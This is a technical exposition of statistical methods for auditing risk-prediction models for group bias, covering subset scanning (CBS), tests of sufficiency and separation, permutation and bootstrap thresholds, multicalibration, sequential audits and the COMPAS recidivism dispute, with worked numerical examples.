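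For people with the outcome, the offset in this group is +0.08. The offset is usually negative where most predictions are below 0.5 and positive where most are above.

CBS sets its significance threshold with a permutation test, which randomly reassigns the group labels across the whole dataset many times and repeats the analysis each time. The original score is significant at the 0.05 level if it exceeds 95 percent of the scores from the shuffled data. If the two groups have the same distribution of predictions and don't differ in other ways, the shuffled datasets contain the same offset, so the threshold adjusts to it and the test doesn't produce extra false alarms.

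However, the permutation test doesn't always remove the offset. An auditor looking only for inflated predictions restricts μ to positive values. If the log-odds for everyone in the protected group were 0.05 too high, the average difference among people without the outcome would rise from about −0.08 to about −0.03. It would still be negative, so F would tend to zero as the data grew, and the audit would miss the inflation.

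The offset also depends on how widely the predictions are spread, which can differ between groups. In the detention example, 100 people in the comparison group all received 0.3, while 50 people in the protected group received 0.1 and 50 received 0.5. The protected group's average difference in log-odds is −0.25, but in the shuffled datasets, which mix the two groups, it is typically about −0.13. The test result could therefore suggest that the protected group's predictions are too low, although both groups have the same average prediction and half of the protected group received a higher prediction than anyone in the comparison group.

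An auditor can avoid the offset by fitting the expected log-odds directly, so that both sides of the comparison are averages of log-odds. In the two-value example, this raises the estimated shift among people without the outcome from 0.29 to 0.34.

### Directions and error rates

In CBS, "under-estimation" means that the expected value is below the observed value. In a separation test the observed value is the prediction, so an inflated risk score counts as under-estimation, the opposite of what most readers would assume. In a sufficiency test the observed value is the outcome, so overstated risk counts as over-estimation.

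| Test | Observed value | Result when risk is overstated | Name in CBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Outcome | q below 1 | Over-estimation |
| Separation of probabilities | Prediction | μ above 0 | Under-estimation |
| Separation of decisions | Decision | q above 1 | Under-estimation |

An audit report is easier to follow if it states the direction in plain words, such as "higher predictions than similar people with the same outcome".

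For yes-or-no decisions, CBS uses the odds multiplier q, with the decision in place of the outcome. To test false positive rates, the auditor keeps only people without the outcome and looks for a q above 1, which means the model flags members of the protected group more often than expected. To test false negative rates, the auditor keeps only people with the outcome and looks for a q below 1, which means the model flags members of the protected group less often than expected.

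Suppose the model in the two-value example flags everyone with a predicted probability of 0.8. At the comparison group's false positive rate of 50/650, we would expect 38.5 false positives among the 500 protected-group members without the outcome, but there were 100. F is highest at q = 3, where it is about 38. The best q is also 3 among people with the outcome, so the model misses a smaller share of them in the protected group than in the comparison group.

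The two outcomes should usually be tested separately. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) describes the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test as the typical choice for yes-or-no predictions. This test makes one table of decisions by group for each outcome and combines the evidence. But suppose there are 100 people in each group with each outcome, and the model is simply less accurate for the protected group:

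| | Flagged, protected group | Flagged, comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Did not have the outcome | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Had the outcome | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

The protected group has ten more flagged people than expected in the first row and ten fewer in the second, so the combined statistic is zero. Yet both error rates are three times as high for the protected group.

### Testing the whole distribution

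Predictions can violate separation even when their averages are equal across groups, as the detention example showed. To detect such a violation, an auditor needs a statistic that compares entire distributions.

One option is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all possible cut-offs, between the shares of the two groups above the cut-off. In the detention example it is 0.5. Among people without the outcome, it equals the largest gap in false positive rates that any cut-off could produce.

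Another option uses all the cut-offs together. Matsui Smola and Smola measure violations of separation with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that depends on a chosen function, the kernel. For suitable kernels, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. With one kernel they use for scores, min(s, s′), the squared distance is the squared difference between the two groups' shares above a cut-off, averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. In the detention example, the shares differ by 0.5 for cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.5 and are equal elsewhere, so the squared distance is 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1.

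Neither statistic is exactly zero in a finite sample, so the auditor needs to know how large each would be by chance. To estimate this, the auditor can shuffle the group labels only among people with the same outcome. If separation holds, the labels are independent of the predictions within each outcome, so every such shuffle is as likely as the original data. The resulting p-value is valid for any statistic and any sample size. Shuffling within outcomes also preserves the groups' base rates, unlike shuffling across the whole dataset.

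DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, recommend shuffling within outcomes when groups have different base rates, but they warn about interpreting a rejection. The null hypothesis of a permutation test is that the groups' distributions are identical. If only their averages are equal, the test can reject far more often than its nominal rate. Suppose 100 people in the protected group each have an even chance of receiving 0.1 or 0.5, and 900 people in the comparison group all receive 0.3. A permutation test of the difference in averages at the 0.05 level would reject about half the time. An auditor would be right to conclude that separation fails, because the distributions differ, but wrong to conclude that one group's average is higher.

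An auditor can fix this by studentizing the statistic, which means dividing the difference by its standard error, estimated separately in the original data and in each shuffled dataset. DiCiccio and colleagues show that this makes the test approximately valid for equal averages in large samples. An auditor can therefore use a studentized difference to test balance and a distributional statistic to test separation.

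### Resampling the group labels

Shuffling within outcomes works when the outcome has only a few values. When it is continuous, such as a patient's medical spending, almost no two people have the same value. *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (Romano, Bates and Candès, 2020) instead draws an artificial group label for each person from the estimated distribution of groups given the outcome. The draw does not use the prediction, so these "fair dummies" satisfy separation by construction.

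In the two-value example, each of the 850 people with the outcome would receive the protected group's label with probability 500/850, or 0.59, and each of the 1,150 people without it with probability 500/1,150, or 0.43. The full test has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, fit a model that guesses each person's prediction from their group and outcome.
3. On the second part, measure that model's error using the real group labels, then measure it again with many sets of artificial labels.
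4. Calculate the p-value as (1 + k)/(1 + m), where m is the number of artificial sets and k is the number of them whose error is no larger than the error with the real labels.

If separation fails, the real labels help the model guess the predictions, so few artificial sets do as well and the p-value is small.

In a simulation where one group made up 90 percent of the population, Romano and colleagues fitted an ordinary linear model whose typical error was 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority. The test gave a p-value of 0.001. After they retrained the model with a penalty for violating separation, the p-value rose to 0.452. The minority's error fell to 3.07, but the majority's rose to 3.35.

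The p-value is valid for any statistic, but the choice of statistic determines which violations the test can detect. Romano and colleagues suggest squared error for continuous predictions, which mainly detects differences in averages. In the detention example, the best guess of a person's prediction is 0.3 in both groups, so the error is about the same with artificial labels as with real ones, and the test has almost no chance of detecting the violation. Using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic with the same artificial labels would allow the test to detect it.

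### Holding covariates fixed as well

Conditional separation also requires matching people on their covariates. If there are only a few covariates, an auditor can sort them into ranges and shuffle group labels among people who have the same outcome and fall in the same ranges. Most of these sets of matched people become too small when there are many covariates.

CBS shuffles across the whole dataset, which avoids small sets but removes the association between group and covariates. Ai and Niu (2026) explain in *Conditional independence testing through marginal permutation* that such a shuffle gives exact p-values if group membership is unrelated to everything else in the data, but is generally invalid for testing conditional independence. In an audit, the protected group may have few close counterparts in the comparison group, which makes the expected values imprecise. Shuffling gives the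 two groups similar covariates and makes the expected values more precise, so the shuffled scores can understate how much the real score varies by chance.

The auditor can instead draw new group labels from a model of group membership given the outcome and covariates, or shuffle labels only among people with similar covariates. Ai and Niu show that an unrestricted shuffle can also work in large samples with the right statistic. To test separation this way, the auditor takes each person's group membership minus its estimated probability given the outcome and covariates, and multiplies it by the prediction minus its expected value given the same variables. The statistic is the average product divided by its standard error. After each shuffle, the auditor refits the model of group membership and recomputes the statistic, including its standard error.

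This guarantee depends on how well the models fit, and it covers a single studentized statistic. It doesn't automatically extend to CBS, which takes the highest score over many subgroups.

### Why calibrated models fail the test

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ between groups, a calibrated but imperfect model must violate balance for at least one outcome. A large enough audit will therefore detect a violation of separation even if every prediction is as accurate as the data allow. In simulations by Boxer and colleagues, separation tests flagged subgroups that had raised base rates but well-calibrated predictions.

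In the two-value example, the multiplier of 3 comes entirely from the protected group having a larger share of people with high predictions. Among people with a given outcome, the odds of having received 0.8 rather than 0.2 equal the odds in the whole group times the ratio of how common that outcome is at 0.8 to how common it is at 0.2. Sufficiency makes this ratio the same in both groups, so only the whole-group odds differ. They are 500/500 = 1 in the protected group and 250/750 = 1/3 in the comparison group, which makes the multiplier 3 for both outcomes.

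The same sensitivity can hide overstated risk. In the altered version of the example, the comparison group had the lower base rate, and only 68 percent of its members with a prediction of 0.8 had the outcome. A test of separation would not detect this overstatement, because separation held exactly.

Matching on covariates removes only the base-rate differences that the covariates explain. In the prior-offences example, the covariate explained the whole difference, so the conditional test had nothing to detect. Base-rate differences that remain among matched people can still trigger the test.

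An auditor can report how much of a gap the base rates account for. As before, let b be a group's base rate, x its average prediction among people with the outcome and y its average among people without it. Let c be its average prediction minus its base rate, which is zero for a calibrated model. Then for any model,

b₀(x₁ − x₀) + (1 − b₀)(y₁ − y₀) = (b₁ − b₀)(1 − x₁ + y₁) + (c₁ − c₀).

The left-hand side is the weighted imbalance between the groups. The first term on the right is the imbalance that a calibrated model with the same base rates and the same x₁ and y₁ would have. The second is the difference between the groups' average prediction errors. In the two-value example, the whole imbalance of 0.096 comes from the first term.

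In the hospital example from Smith and colleagues, by contrast, unequal base rates seem to explain less than half of the imbalance. The published rates imply that about 17 percent of the women and 14 percent of the men died. The weighted imbalance is 0.056, of which the base rates account for about 0.021. The remaining 0.035 arises because the model's predictions were, on average, about three percentage points too high for women and roughly right for men. These figures are approximate because the published rates are rounded. The model's positive and negative predictive values did not differ significantly between women and men, so an auditor who compared only those would have missed the discrepancy.

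The second term can be zero even if the model is miscalibrated at particular predictions, because errors can cancel out. An auditor should therefore report the sufficiency test next to the separation test, along with each group's base rate and the gap for each outcome.

Pfohl and colleagues also recommend stating assumptions about why the groups differ. If an auditor assumes label shift, a violation of separation is evidence that the assumption is wrong or that the model uses other information related to the group. In the other situations they describe, an auditor can't tell a biased model from an accurate one by a violation alone.

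## Searching many subgroups without false alarms

An auditor who doesn't know where a model errs has to test many subgroups, and some of them will look biased by chance. Suppose there are four covariates with five values each. A subgroup can include any nonempty set of values of each covariate. Five values have 2⁵ − 1 = 31 such sets, so there are 31⁴ = 923,521 subgroups. If the model is unbiased and each test has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about 46,000 subgroups will give a statistically significant result.

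The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Each subgroup would then need a p-value below about 5 in 100 million, which raises the threshold for the score F from 1.92 to about 14.8. In the earlier example of 100 people with a prediction of 0.3, F exceeds 1.92 at 40 outcomes but doesn't exceed 14.8 until 57. The correction is stricter than necessary because subgroups overlap. Men under 25 are also part of the subgroup of all people under 25, so a chance excess in one often appears in the other.

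Real audits can involve far fewer subgroups. An audit of COMPAS for racial bias might define subgroups by sex, two age ranges, two levels of charge and three ranges of prior offences. Each subgroup can include one or more values of each attribute, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 subgroups, and a computer can easily test them all.

### Multicalibration and multiaccuracy

A model is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, up to a tolerance, in every subgroup of a large specified collection. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, write the condition as

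|E[h · g · (Y − P)]| ≤ ατ

for every subgroup in the collection and every interval of predictions. Here h is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else, g is 1 for people whose prediction is in the interval and 0 otherwise, α is the tolerance and τ is a scale.

A common choice is τ = 1, which makes the condition weak for small subgroups because the left-hand side is an average over the whole population. With α = 0.01, the condition allows an average error of up to 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 in the predictions for a subgroup that makes up 2 percent of the population. Tax and colleagues instead use a scale that shrinks as the subgroup gets smaller, τ² = E[h · P(1 − P)]. If everyone in this subgroup has a prediction of 0.4, the largest permitted average error is about 0.035.

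Multiaccuracy is a weaker condition that requires the average error to be close to zero in each subgroup, but not in each interval of predictions within it. In an earlier example, 100 people received a prediction of 0.2 and 30 had the outcome, while another 100 received 0.8 and 70 had it. These errors cancel, so the subgroup satisfies multiaccuracy but not multicalibration. The odds-multiplier score F also misses errors that cancel. A scan that uses the model's own predictions as expected values therefore searches for violations of multiaccuracy, unless the auditor also uses the prediction to define subgroups.

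Neither condition compares a protected group with its counterpart. If a model's predictions are 0.1 too high for men over 25 in both groups, the model is not multicalibrated, but the error doesn't differ between the groups. If a model is exactly multicalibrated for a collection that lists the protected and comparison members of each subgroup separately, sufficiency holds in every subgroup. If multicalibration holds only within a tolerance, sufficiency holds only approximately, because the predictions can be slightly too high for one group and slightly too low for the other. Even a multicalibrated model violates separation when base rates differ.

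### Finding the best set of values for one covariate

Fast subset scanning finds the highest-scoring subgroup without calculating the score of each one. It relies on the score being additive: for a fixed odds multiplier q, a subgroup's score is the sum of its members' contributions,

yᵢ log q − log(1 − pᵢ + qpᵢ).

Suppose the covariate is age, with four bands of 100 people, and everyone has an expected probability of 0.3. We would expect 30 outcomes in each band.

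| Age band | Observed outcomes | Range of q where the band's contribution is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 42 | 1 to 2.8 |
| 25 to 34 | 38 | 1 to 2.0 |
| 35 to 49 | 31 | 1 to 1.1 |
| 50 or over | 24 | 0.5 to 1 |

For any given q, the best subgroup contains exactly the bands with a positive contribution. This leaves four candidates out of the 15 possible sets of bands.

| Range of q | Best set of bands | Score at its best q |
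|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 50 or over | 0.89 |
| 1 to 1.1 | Under 25, 25 to 34, 35 to 49 | 3.37 |
| 1.1 to 2.0 | Under 25, 25 to 34 | 4.52 |
| 2.0 to 2.8 | Under 25 | 3.23 |

The highest-scoring subgroup is everyone under 35. The scan can skip a combination such as "under 25 or at least 50" because no value of q makes both age groups' contributions positive.

In this example, the bands share an endpoint at q = 1, where every contribution is zero. A complexity penalty, explained below, moves the endpoints apart. Four values can then have up to eight different endpoints, with at most seven intervals between them. Each interval has one best set, so the scan has to check at most seven of the 15 possible sets. Boxer and colleagues give the general limit as 2n − 1 sets for a covariate with n values, compared with 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets. For 20 values, this is 39 sets instead of more than a million.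 The same argument applies to their separation test of probabilities, because its score is additive for a fixed log-odds shift μ.

### The complexity penalty

The highest-scoring subgroup can be defined by a long list of covariate values that fits chance variation and is hard to interpret. An auditor can discourage this by subtracting a fixed penalty from the score for each value in the definition. A covariate adds no penalty if the subgroup includes all its values, because it then doesn't restrict the subgroup.

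In the age example, the size of the penalty determines which subgroup wins.

| Penalty per value | Under 35 | Under 25 | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.52 | 3.23 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 2.52 | 2.23 | 1.31 |
| 1.5 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.31 |

Boxer and colleagues used a penalty of 1 for COMPAS. When Zhang and Neill added a penalty to their scan of the same data, the scores of two subgroups fell slightly, from 28.6 to 24.5 and from 17.0 to 16.0, while the number of covariates defining them fell from four to two and from five to three. The auditor should choose the penalty before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting the most striking subgroup is another form of searching.

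### Searching several covariates

With several covariates, the scan improves the subgroup one covariate at a time:

1. Start with everyone in the protected group.
2. Pick a covariate at random and find its best set of values, keeping the current choices for the other covariates.
3. Repeat with other covariates until none of them can raise the score.
4. Start again from a randomly chosen subgroup, and keep the best result from all the starts.

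This procedure is called coordinate ascent. Each step finds the best set for one covariate, but the search can stop before it reaches the best subgroup. Suppose outcomes exceed predictions among men under 25, and by more among women over 50, while predictions for everyone else are correct. A search that reaches men under 25 will stop there, because changing only the sex or only the age lowers the score. Searching again from a new starting point may find the women over 50. Boxer and colleagues cite a proof that a similar algorithm, given enough starts, has a high probability of coming close to the best subgroup. They used 500 starts for their COMPAS results.

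Searching over sets of values helps when an error affects several related subgroups. Zhang and Neill simulated data with four covariates that each had six values, and added 1.5 to the true log-odds of 100 people. They compared their scan with a lasso regression that looked for combinations of covariate values associated with prediction errors. The lasso was better when all 100 people shared one combination of two or three values. When the same error was spread across several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the lasso.

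### Testing the best subgroup found

The subgroup of people under 35 scored 4.52. If the auditor had chosen it in advance, the p-value would be about 0.003. A Bonferroni correction for the 15 possible sets of bands raises this to 0.04. With many covariates, an auditor needs a less conservative correction that still accounts for the search.

The permutation test in CBS provides one. After each shuffle of the group labels, Boxer and colleagues re-estimate the expected values, repeat the entire search and record only the highest score. They set the significance threshold from these scores. Each repeated search has the same opportunities to find a high score by luck as the real one, so the threshold also accounts for how much the subgroups overlap.

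The threshold depends on the data and the protected group, so an auditor has to repeat the procedure for each protected group, which can be slow. One COMPAS scan with 150 starts took about 90 seconds, so a thousand shuffles run one at a time on the same machine would take about 25 hours.

Zhang and Neill use a parametric bootstrap instead. They keep the covariates and predicted probabilities fixed and draw a new outcome for each person from that person's predicted probability, as if the predictions were correct. They then repeat the search on each simulated dataset. This suits their question of whether the model's predictions are correct.

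### Does shuffling everyone's label test the right hypothesis?

Shuffling group labels across everyone removes any difference in covariates between the groups, but the null hypothesis of CBS allows such differences. The expected values can therefore be more precise in the shuffled data than in the real data, which can set the threshold too low.

Suppose the protected and comparison groups each have 200 people. The protected group has 100 people with long criminal records, and the comparison group has ten. People with long records have a 60 percent chance of the outcome in both groups, so there is no bias. If the event model estimates a separate rate for each type of record, the expected rate for people with long records comes from the ten in the comparison group. The chance that four or fewer of those ten have the outcome is 17 percent. If four do, CBS calculates an expected count of 40 outcomes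 among the 100 protected-group members with long records. About 60 of them will have the outcome, which gives a score of about 8.1.

After shuffling, each group has about 55 people with long records, so the expected rate is much more precise. For a test of this one subgroup, the shuffled data would give a threshold of about 3.8. The score from the real data exceeds this threshold about 40 percent of the time, even though the false-alarm rate is supposed to be 5 percent.

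The example is extreme, and the problem would be smaller with a model that shares information between types of record, such as the logistic regression in CBS. But the example shows that the permutation test doesn't guarantee its stated false-alarm rate when few members of the comparison group resemble the protected group. Boxer and colleagues mention the opposite risk, that poor expected values in the shuffled data could hide a real bias. Their 2023 simulations measured how accurately the scans located planted errors, but didn't measure how often the permutation test gave false alarms.

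An auditor testing sufficiency can avoid the problem by adapting the parametric bootstrap. The auditor keeps each person's group label, covariates and prediction, and draws new outcomes for both groups from the model fitted to the comparison group. The auditor then refits that model and repeats the search. In the example where four of the ten people had the outcome, this gives a threshold above 20, so a score of 8.1 is no longer significant. The method, like the expected values, depends on the fitted model being approximately right.

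### How well the CBS scans locate planted errors

Boxer and colleagues tested CBS on 100 semi-synthetic datasets, which combined real covariates from the COMPAS data with simulated predictions and outcomes. For each dataset they chose a protected group at random. They then picked two covariates and included each of their values in the target subgroup with probability 0.5.

Each person's true log-odds were the sum of random weights for their covariate values and an individual term with a standard deviation of 0.6. The prediction was the true log-odds plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, converted to a probability. The researchers then changed the target subgroup in one of three ways, leaving the comparison group alone:

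- Raised predictions: they added up to a chosen amount to the predicted log-odds, so the predictions became too high.
- Lowered outcome rates: they subtracted an amount from the true log-odds and drew new outcomes, so the original predictions became too high.
- Base-rate shift: they changed the true and predicted log-odds by the same amount, so the predictions stayed well calibrated.

A change of one unit in log-odds is large. It would raise a prediction of 0.4 to 0.64 or lower a true probability of 0.4 to 0.20.

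The researchers measured accuracy as the number of people in both the target subgroup and the detected subgroup, divided by the number in at least one of them. If each contains 100 people and they share 50, the accuracy is 50/150, or 0.33.

| Scan | Raised predictions | Lowered outcome rates | Base-rate shift without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of probabilities | Located; accuracy approached 1 for large errors | Located; among the most accurate | Not flagged |
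| Sufficiency of decisions | Located, but accuracy did not approach 1 | Located; among the most accurate | Flagged when the base rate was much lower |
| Separation of probabilities and of decisions | Located; the most accurate | Located, but accuracy did not approach 1 | Flagged when the base rate was higher |

The first two changes both make the predicted log-odds too high by the same amount, but lowering the outcome rates also gives the subgroup a lower base rate than its counterpart. Lowering the true log-odds by one unit and then raising both the true and predicted log-odds by one unit is equivalent to raising only the predictions. This explains the results when the researchers combined an error with a base-rate shift. After they lowered the outcome rates, the separation scans were almost perfectly accurate with a large upward base-rate shift and almost useless with a large downward one.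 The sufficiency scan of probabilities remained accurate throughout.

An auditor looking for miscalibration should therefore prefer that scan. A subgroup found by a separation scan could have inflated predictions, a higher base rate or both.

Boxer and colleagues also compared CBS with two methods designed to find and correct errors in subgroups. GerryFair uses linear regressions to find people whose predictions lead to unusually high error rates. Multiaccuracy Boost uses ridge regressions, which are linear regressions that limit the size of the coefficients, to find and correct errors among everyone, people with predictions above 0.5, or the rest. All four CBS scans located the planted errors more accurately than either method. Neither GerryFair nor Multiaccuracy Boost flagged base-rate shifts.

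The gap narrowed when the error covered the whole protected group. Multiaccuracy Boost then came close to CBS for both kinds of error, and GerryFair came close for raised predictions. CBS had its largest advantage in small subgroups.

The design favored CBS in some respects. The target subgroups were the kind CBS searches for, defined by sets of covariate values, and the error was a constant change in log-odds. The other methods look for errors in the whole population, so the researchers adapted them to look for errors in one direction, then discarded members of the comparison group from the results. They acknowledge that real biases may follow less regular patterns. In the 2026 journal version, Boxer and colleagues again report that CBS has substantially higher detection power than similar methods.

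### Testing whether any subgroup is miscalibrated

An auditor may first want to know whether any subgroup has a problem, without identifying which one. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* provides a test. The auditor sets a tolerance, such as 0.025, and the null hypothesis is that no one's predicted probability differs from the true one by more than that.

The auditor splits the data and uses one part to train several models that predict the original model's errors. In the other part, the auditor ranks people by the size of their predicted error, multiplies each person's predicted error by their observed error, and adds up the products, starting with the person whose predicted error is largest. The test statistic is the maximum of this cumulative sum, which should rise and then level off or fall if the original model predicts badly for some group.

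For example, suppose an error model predicts that risk is underestimated by 0.2 for 100 people and by 0.05 for 400 others. If the 100 people have 15 more outcomes than the tolerance allows, the sum rises to 15 × 0.2 = 3.0. If the other 400 have two fewer than it allows, the sum falls to 2.9. The sum peaks after 100 people, which suggests that about 100 are affected. To check whether a peak of 3.0 is unusual, the auditor simulates outcomes with errors at the edge of the tolerance.

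With a single split, the test's false-alarm rate is at or below the stated level for any sample size. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data serves in turn as test data, increases power but gives this guarantee only in large samples. Trying many error models reduces the paper's lower limit on power only slightly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

Trying different types of error model helps. In the simulations, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, which had already learned most of the patterns that such a method can find. Kernel logistic regression, which fits smooth curves, became more useful as the sample grew. The cumulative-sum test had higher power than four alternatives in every setting. The badly predicted people made up between 25 and 80 percent of the population, so these simulations don't show how well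 the test works for very small subgroups.

### Bounding the error in every subgroup

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that errors are small, so Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate confidence bounds that hold for all subgroups at once. The bounds apply to the difference between a model's performance in a subgroup, such as its false positive rate, and a target, such as the rate for the whole population. They set the width of the bounds by bootstrapping the largest difference across all subgroups.

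The bounds let an auditor certify that performance is acceptable in certain subgroups. Cherian and Candès illustrate this with a method whose prediction intervals should contain the true value 90 percent of the time. They divided a covariate's range, 0 to 5, into 1,275 overlapping intervals. With 95 percent confidence, the prediction intervals contained the true value at least 80.2 percent of the time in every covariate interval of length 1, and at least 83.0 percent in every one of length 2. Bounds are wider for smaller subgroups, and the auditing method makes them more cautious below a chosen size because the bootstrap becomes unreliable there.

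To flag subgroups that perform badly, they limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. This is less strict than limiting the chance of even one false alarm. At a rate of 10 percent, an auditor who flags 20 subgroups should expect about two false flags. This guarantee is reasonable if each flag leads to further investigation, but a permutation test of the single best subgroup is more appropriate if one finding will decide whether a court can use the model.

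Their method needs only predictions and outcomes for data the model wasn't trained on, and it works for many measures of performance. However, comparing a subgroup's false positive rate with the population's doesn't hold covariates fixed, so it doesn't measure the same thing as CBS.

### Learning the subgroups from the outcomes

The methods so far either need the auditor to sort covariates into ranges or use the model's errors to find subgroups. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, instead group people whose covariates predict the outcome in similar ways. They train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and treat two people as similar if many of the trees put them in the same final category. A second grouping weights each covariate using a linear model. The combined audit uses both groupings, with a stricter threshold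 for each.

They call the resulting subgroups pockets. They form the pockets on one part of the data and test them on another, so the outcomes that suggested a pocket aren't also used as evidence against the model. In each pocket, they estimate the average prediction error and how much it differs between the protected and comparison groups. For each grouping, they use a single bootstrap to set the width of all the confidence intervals. They don't test pockets with too few people or expected outcomes.

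Modenesi and colleagues planted errors in simulated data and compared their pockets with other ways of forming subgroups, such as bins of predicted risk, but not with CBS. They scored each method by how well the people it flagged matched those affected by the errors. The table compares the combined audit with the strongest available alternative in each scenario.

| Planted error | Scenarios | Won | No clear difference | Lost |
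|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected group only | 17 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Both groups, smaller error | 15 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Both groups, larger error | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 |

For yes-or-no outcomes, the smaller error was five percentage points and the larger was ten. With the smaller error, the combined audit performed worse all three times than a method that used the model's errors to form subgroups. In two of these cases, the error depended on a covariate unrelated to the outcome, so the forest had no basis for separating people by it. In the third, the error affected only people at one end of a covariate with a U-shaped relationship to risk.

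The false alarm rate was usually near or below 5 percent. The exception was the test of average error when people came from 150 separate units, such as hospitals, and outcomes within a unit were related. In that case, the combined audit gave a false alarm in 9.1 percent of datasets without any error.

### Sequential audits

When outcomes are expensive to collect, an auditor may want to look at each result before deciding whom to check next. Repeating an ordinary test after every result eventually produces a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that limit the chance of a false alarm even when the auditor chooses cases along the way and stops at any time.

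Their method works like a series of bets. Suppose a system should be right at least 80 percent of the time in every subgroup above a minimum size, and the auditor bets that it is right only 60 percent of the time in one of them. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.2 = 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the system is right exactly 80 percent of the time, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 percent. If 12 of 30 answers are wrong, as expected when the true rate is 60 percent, the stake reaches about 23, and the auditor can report a failure.

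A system can pass such an audit because the auditor searched badly. Zhou and colleagues simulated a question-answering system that did poorly on chemistry. An auditor who already knew the weak area could report it after 15 to 25 answers, but auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed the system. They prove that passing is evidence of good performance in every sufficiently large subgroup only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure.

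They tested accuracy, not calibration, but an auditor could make the same kind of bet on predicted probabilities. The auditor would choose a number q in advance, multiply the predicted odds by q, and then multiply the stake by the ratio of the outcome's adjusted probability to its original one. This tests the model's own predictions. Comparing groups is harder, because the expected values are estimates and the factor applied to the stake may not average exactly 1.

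### Correcting a model without listing subgroups

MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues developed at Meta, changes predictions instead of testing them. The user chooses covariates but doesn't have to define subgroups. MCGrad trains a set of decision trees on the covariates and the model's current predictions, then uses the trees to correct the predictions. The corrected predictions may have new errors, so it repeats the process until another round would make predictions worse on data held back for checking.

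In live comparisons, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which adjusts only the intercept and slope of the log-odds, for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it reduced expected calibration error for 86.0 percent and log loss, a measure of overall prediction error, for 88.7 percent.

These results show that the corrections were useful, but not whether a particular group received biased predictions. The company's measure of multicalibration error is closer to a test. For each subgroup, it finds the range of predictions with the largest total error and divides that error by the standard deviation it would have if the model were calibrated. It then reports the highest ratio for any subgroup. Even if the model is calibrated, this ratio averages about 1.6 for one large subgroup, and the highest of many such ratios will be larger. An auditor would need simulated outcomes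 to decide whether a given value is unusual.

### Choosing a search method

The methods answer different questions, so higher power in one simulation is not enough reason to prefer one of them.

| Method | Comparison | Protection against false alarms | Data in reported tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS (Boxer and colleagues) | Protected group with similar comparison-group members | Permutation test, not exact when covariates differ between groups | 6,172 defendants |
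| Cumulative-sum test (*Is this model reliable for everyone?*) | Predictions with outcomes | Holds at any sample size with a single split | 4,000 to 8,000 patients |
| Simultaneous bounds (Cherian and Candès) | Each subgroup with a chosen target | Holds in large samples | 6,781 defendants |
| Pockets (Modenesi and colleagues) | Predictions with outcomes, and the difference between groups | Checked by simulation | 10,000 to 50,000 simulated people, 30 percent of them in the test |
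| Sequential audit (Zhou and colleagues) | Each subgroup with a fixed target | Holds whenever the auditor stops | As few as 20 answers |

An auditor comparing a protected group with its counterpart can use either CBS or pockets. CBS matches people more closely and finds a subgroup that is easy to describe, such as men over 25 with few prior offences. Pockets use separate data for the search and the test, which protects against false alarms from the search but leaves fewer people to test. The auditor can also separate the search from the test with CBS, by finding a subgroup in half the data and testing only that subgroup in the other half.

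No search method can make up for a lack of data about small subgroups. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, sorted people in a widely used census dataset into cells whose members had identical recorded attributes. They found that 37 percent of non-white people were in cells of 25 or fewer, compared with 9 percent of white people. Suppose everyone in a cell of 25 has a prediction of 0.4, so the model predicts ten outcomes. If the auditor had planned to test that cell alone, 15 outcomes would be enough for a significant result. After a Bonferroni correction for 923,521 subgroups, the auditor would need 23.

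## What audits of real risk scores have found

### The COMPAS dispute

ProPublica followed 7,214 Broward County defendants for two years and recorded who was arrested again. It counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a flag. These are its figures for black and white defendants.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
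| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica based its case against COMPAS on comparisons between black and white defendants with the same outcome. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it failed to flag 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants. Both comparisons test separation, and COMPAS fails both by a wide margin.

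Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, tested for sufficiency by comparing new arrest rates among the defendants the score flagged. The rates were 63 percent for black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants, so a flag indicated roughly the same risk for both groups. Because the base rates in the table differ, at 51 and 39 percent, no imperfect score could have satisfied both sufficiency and separation exactly.

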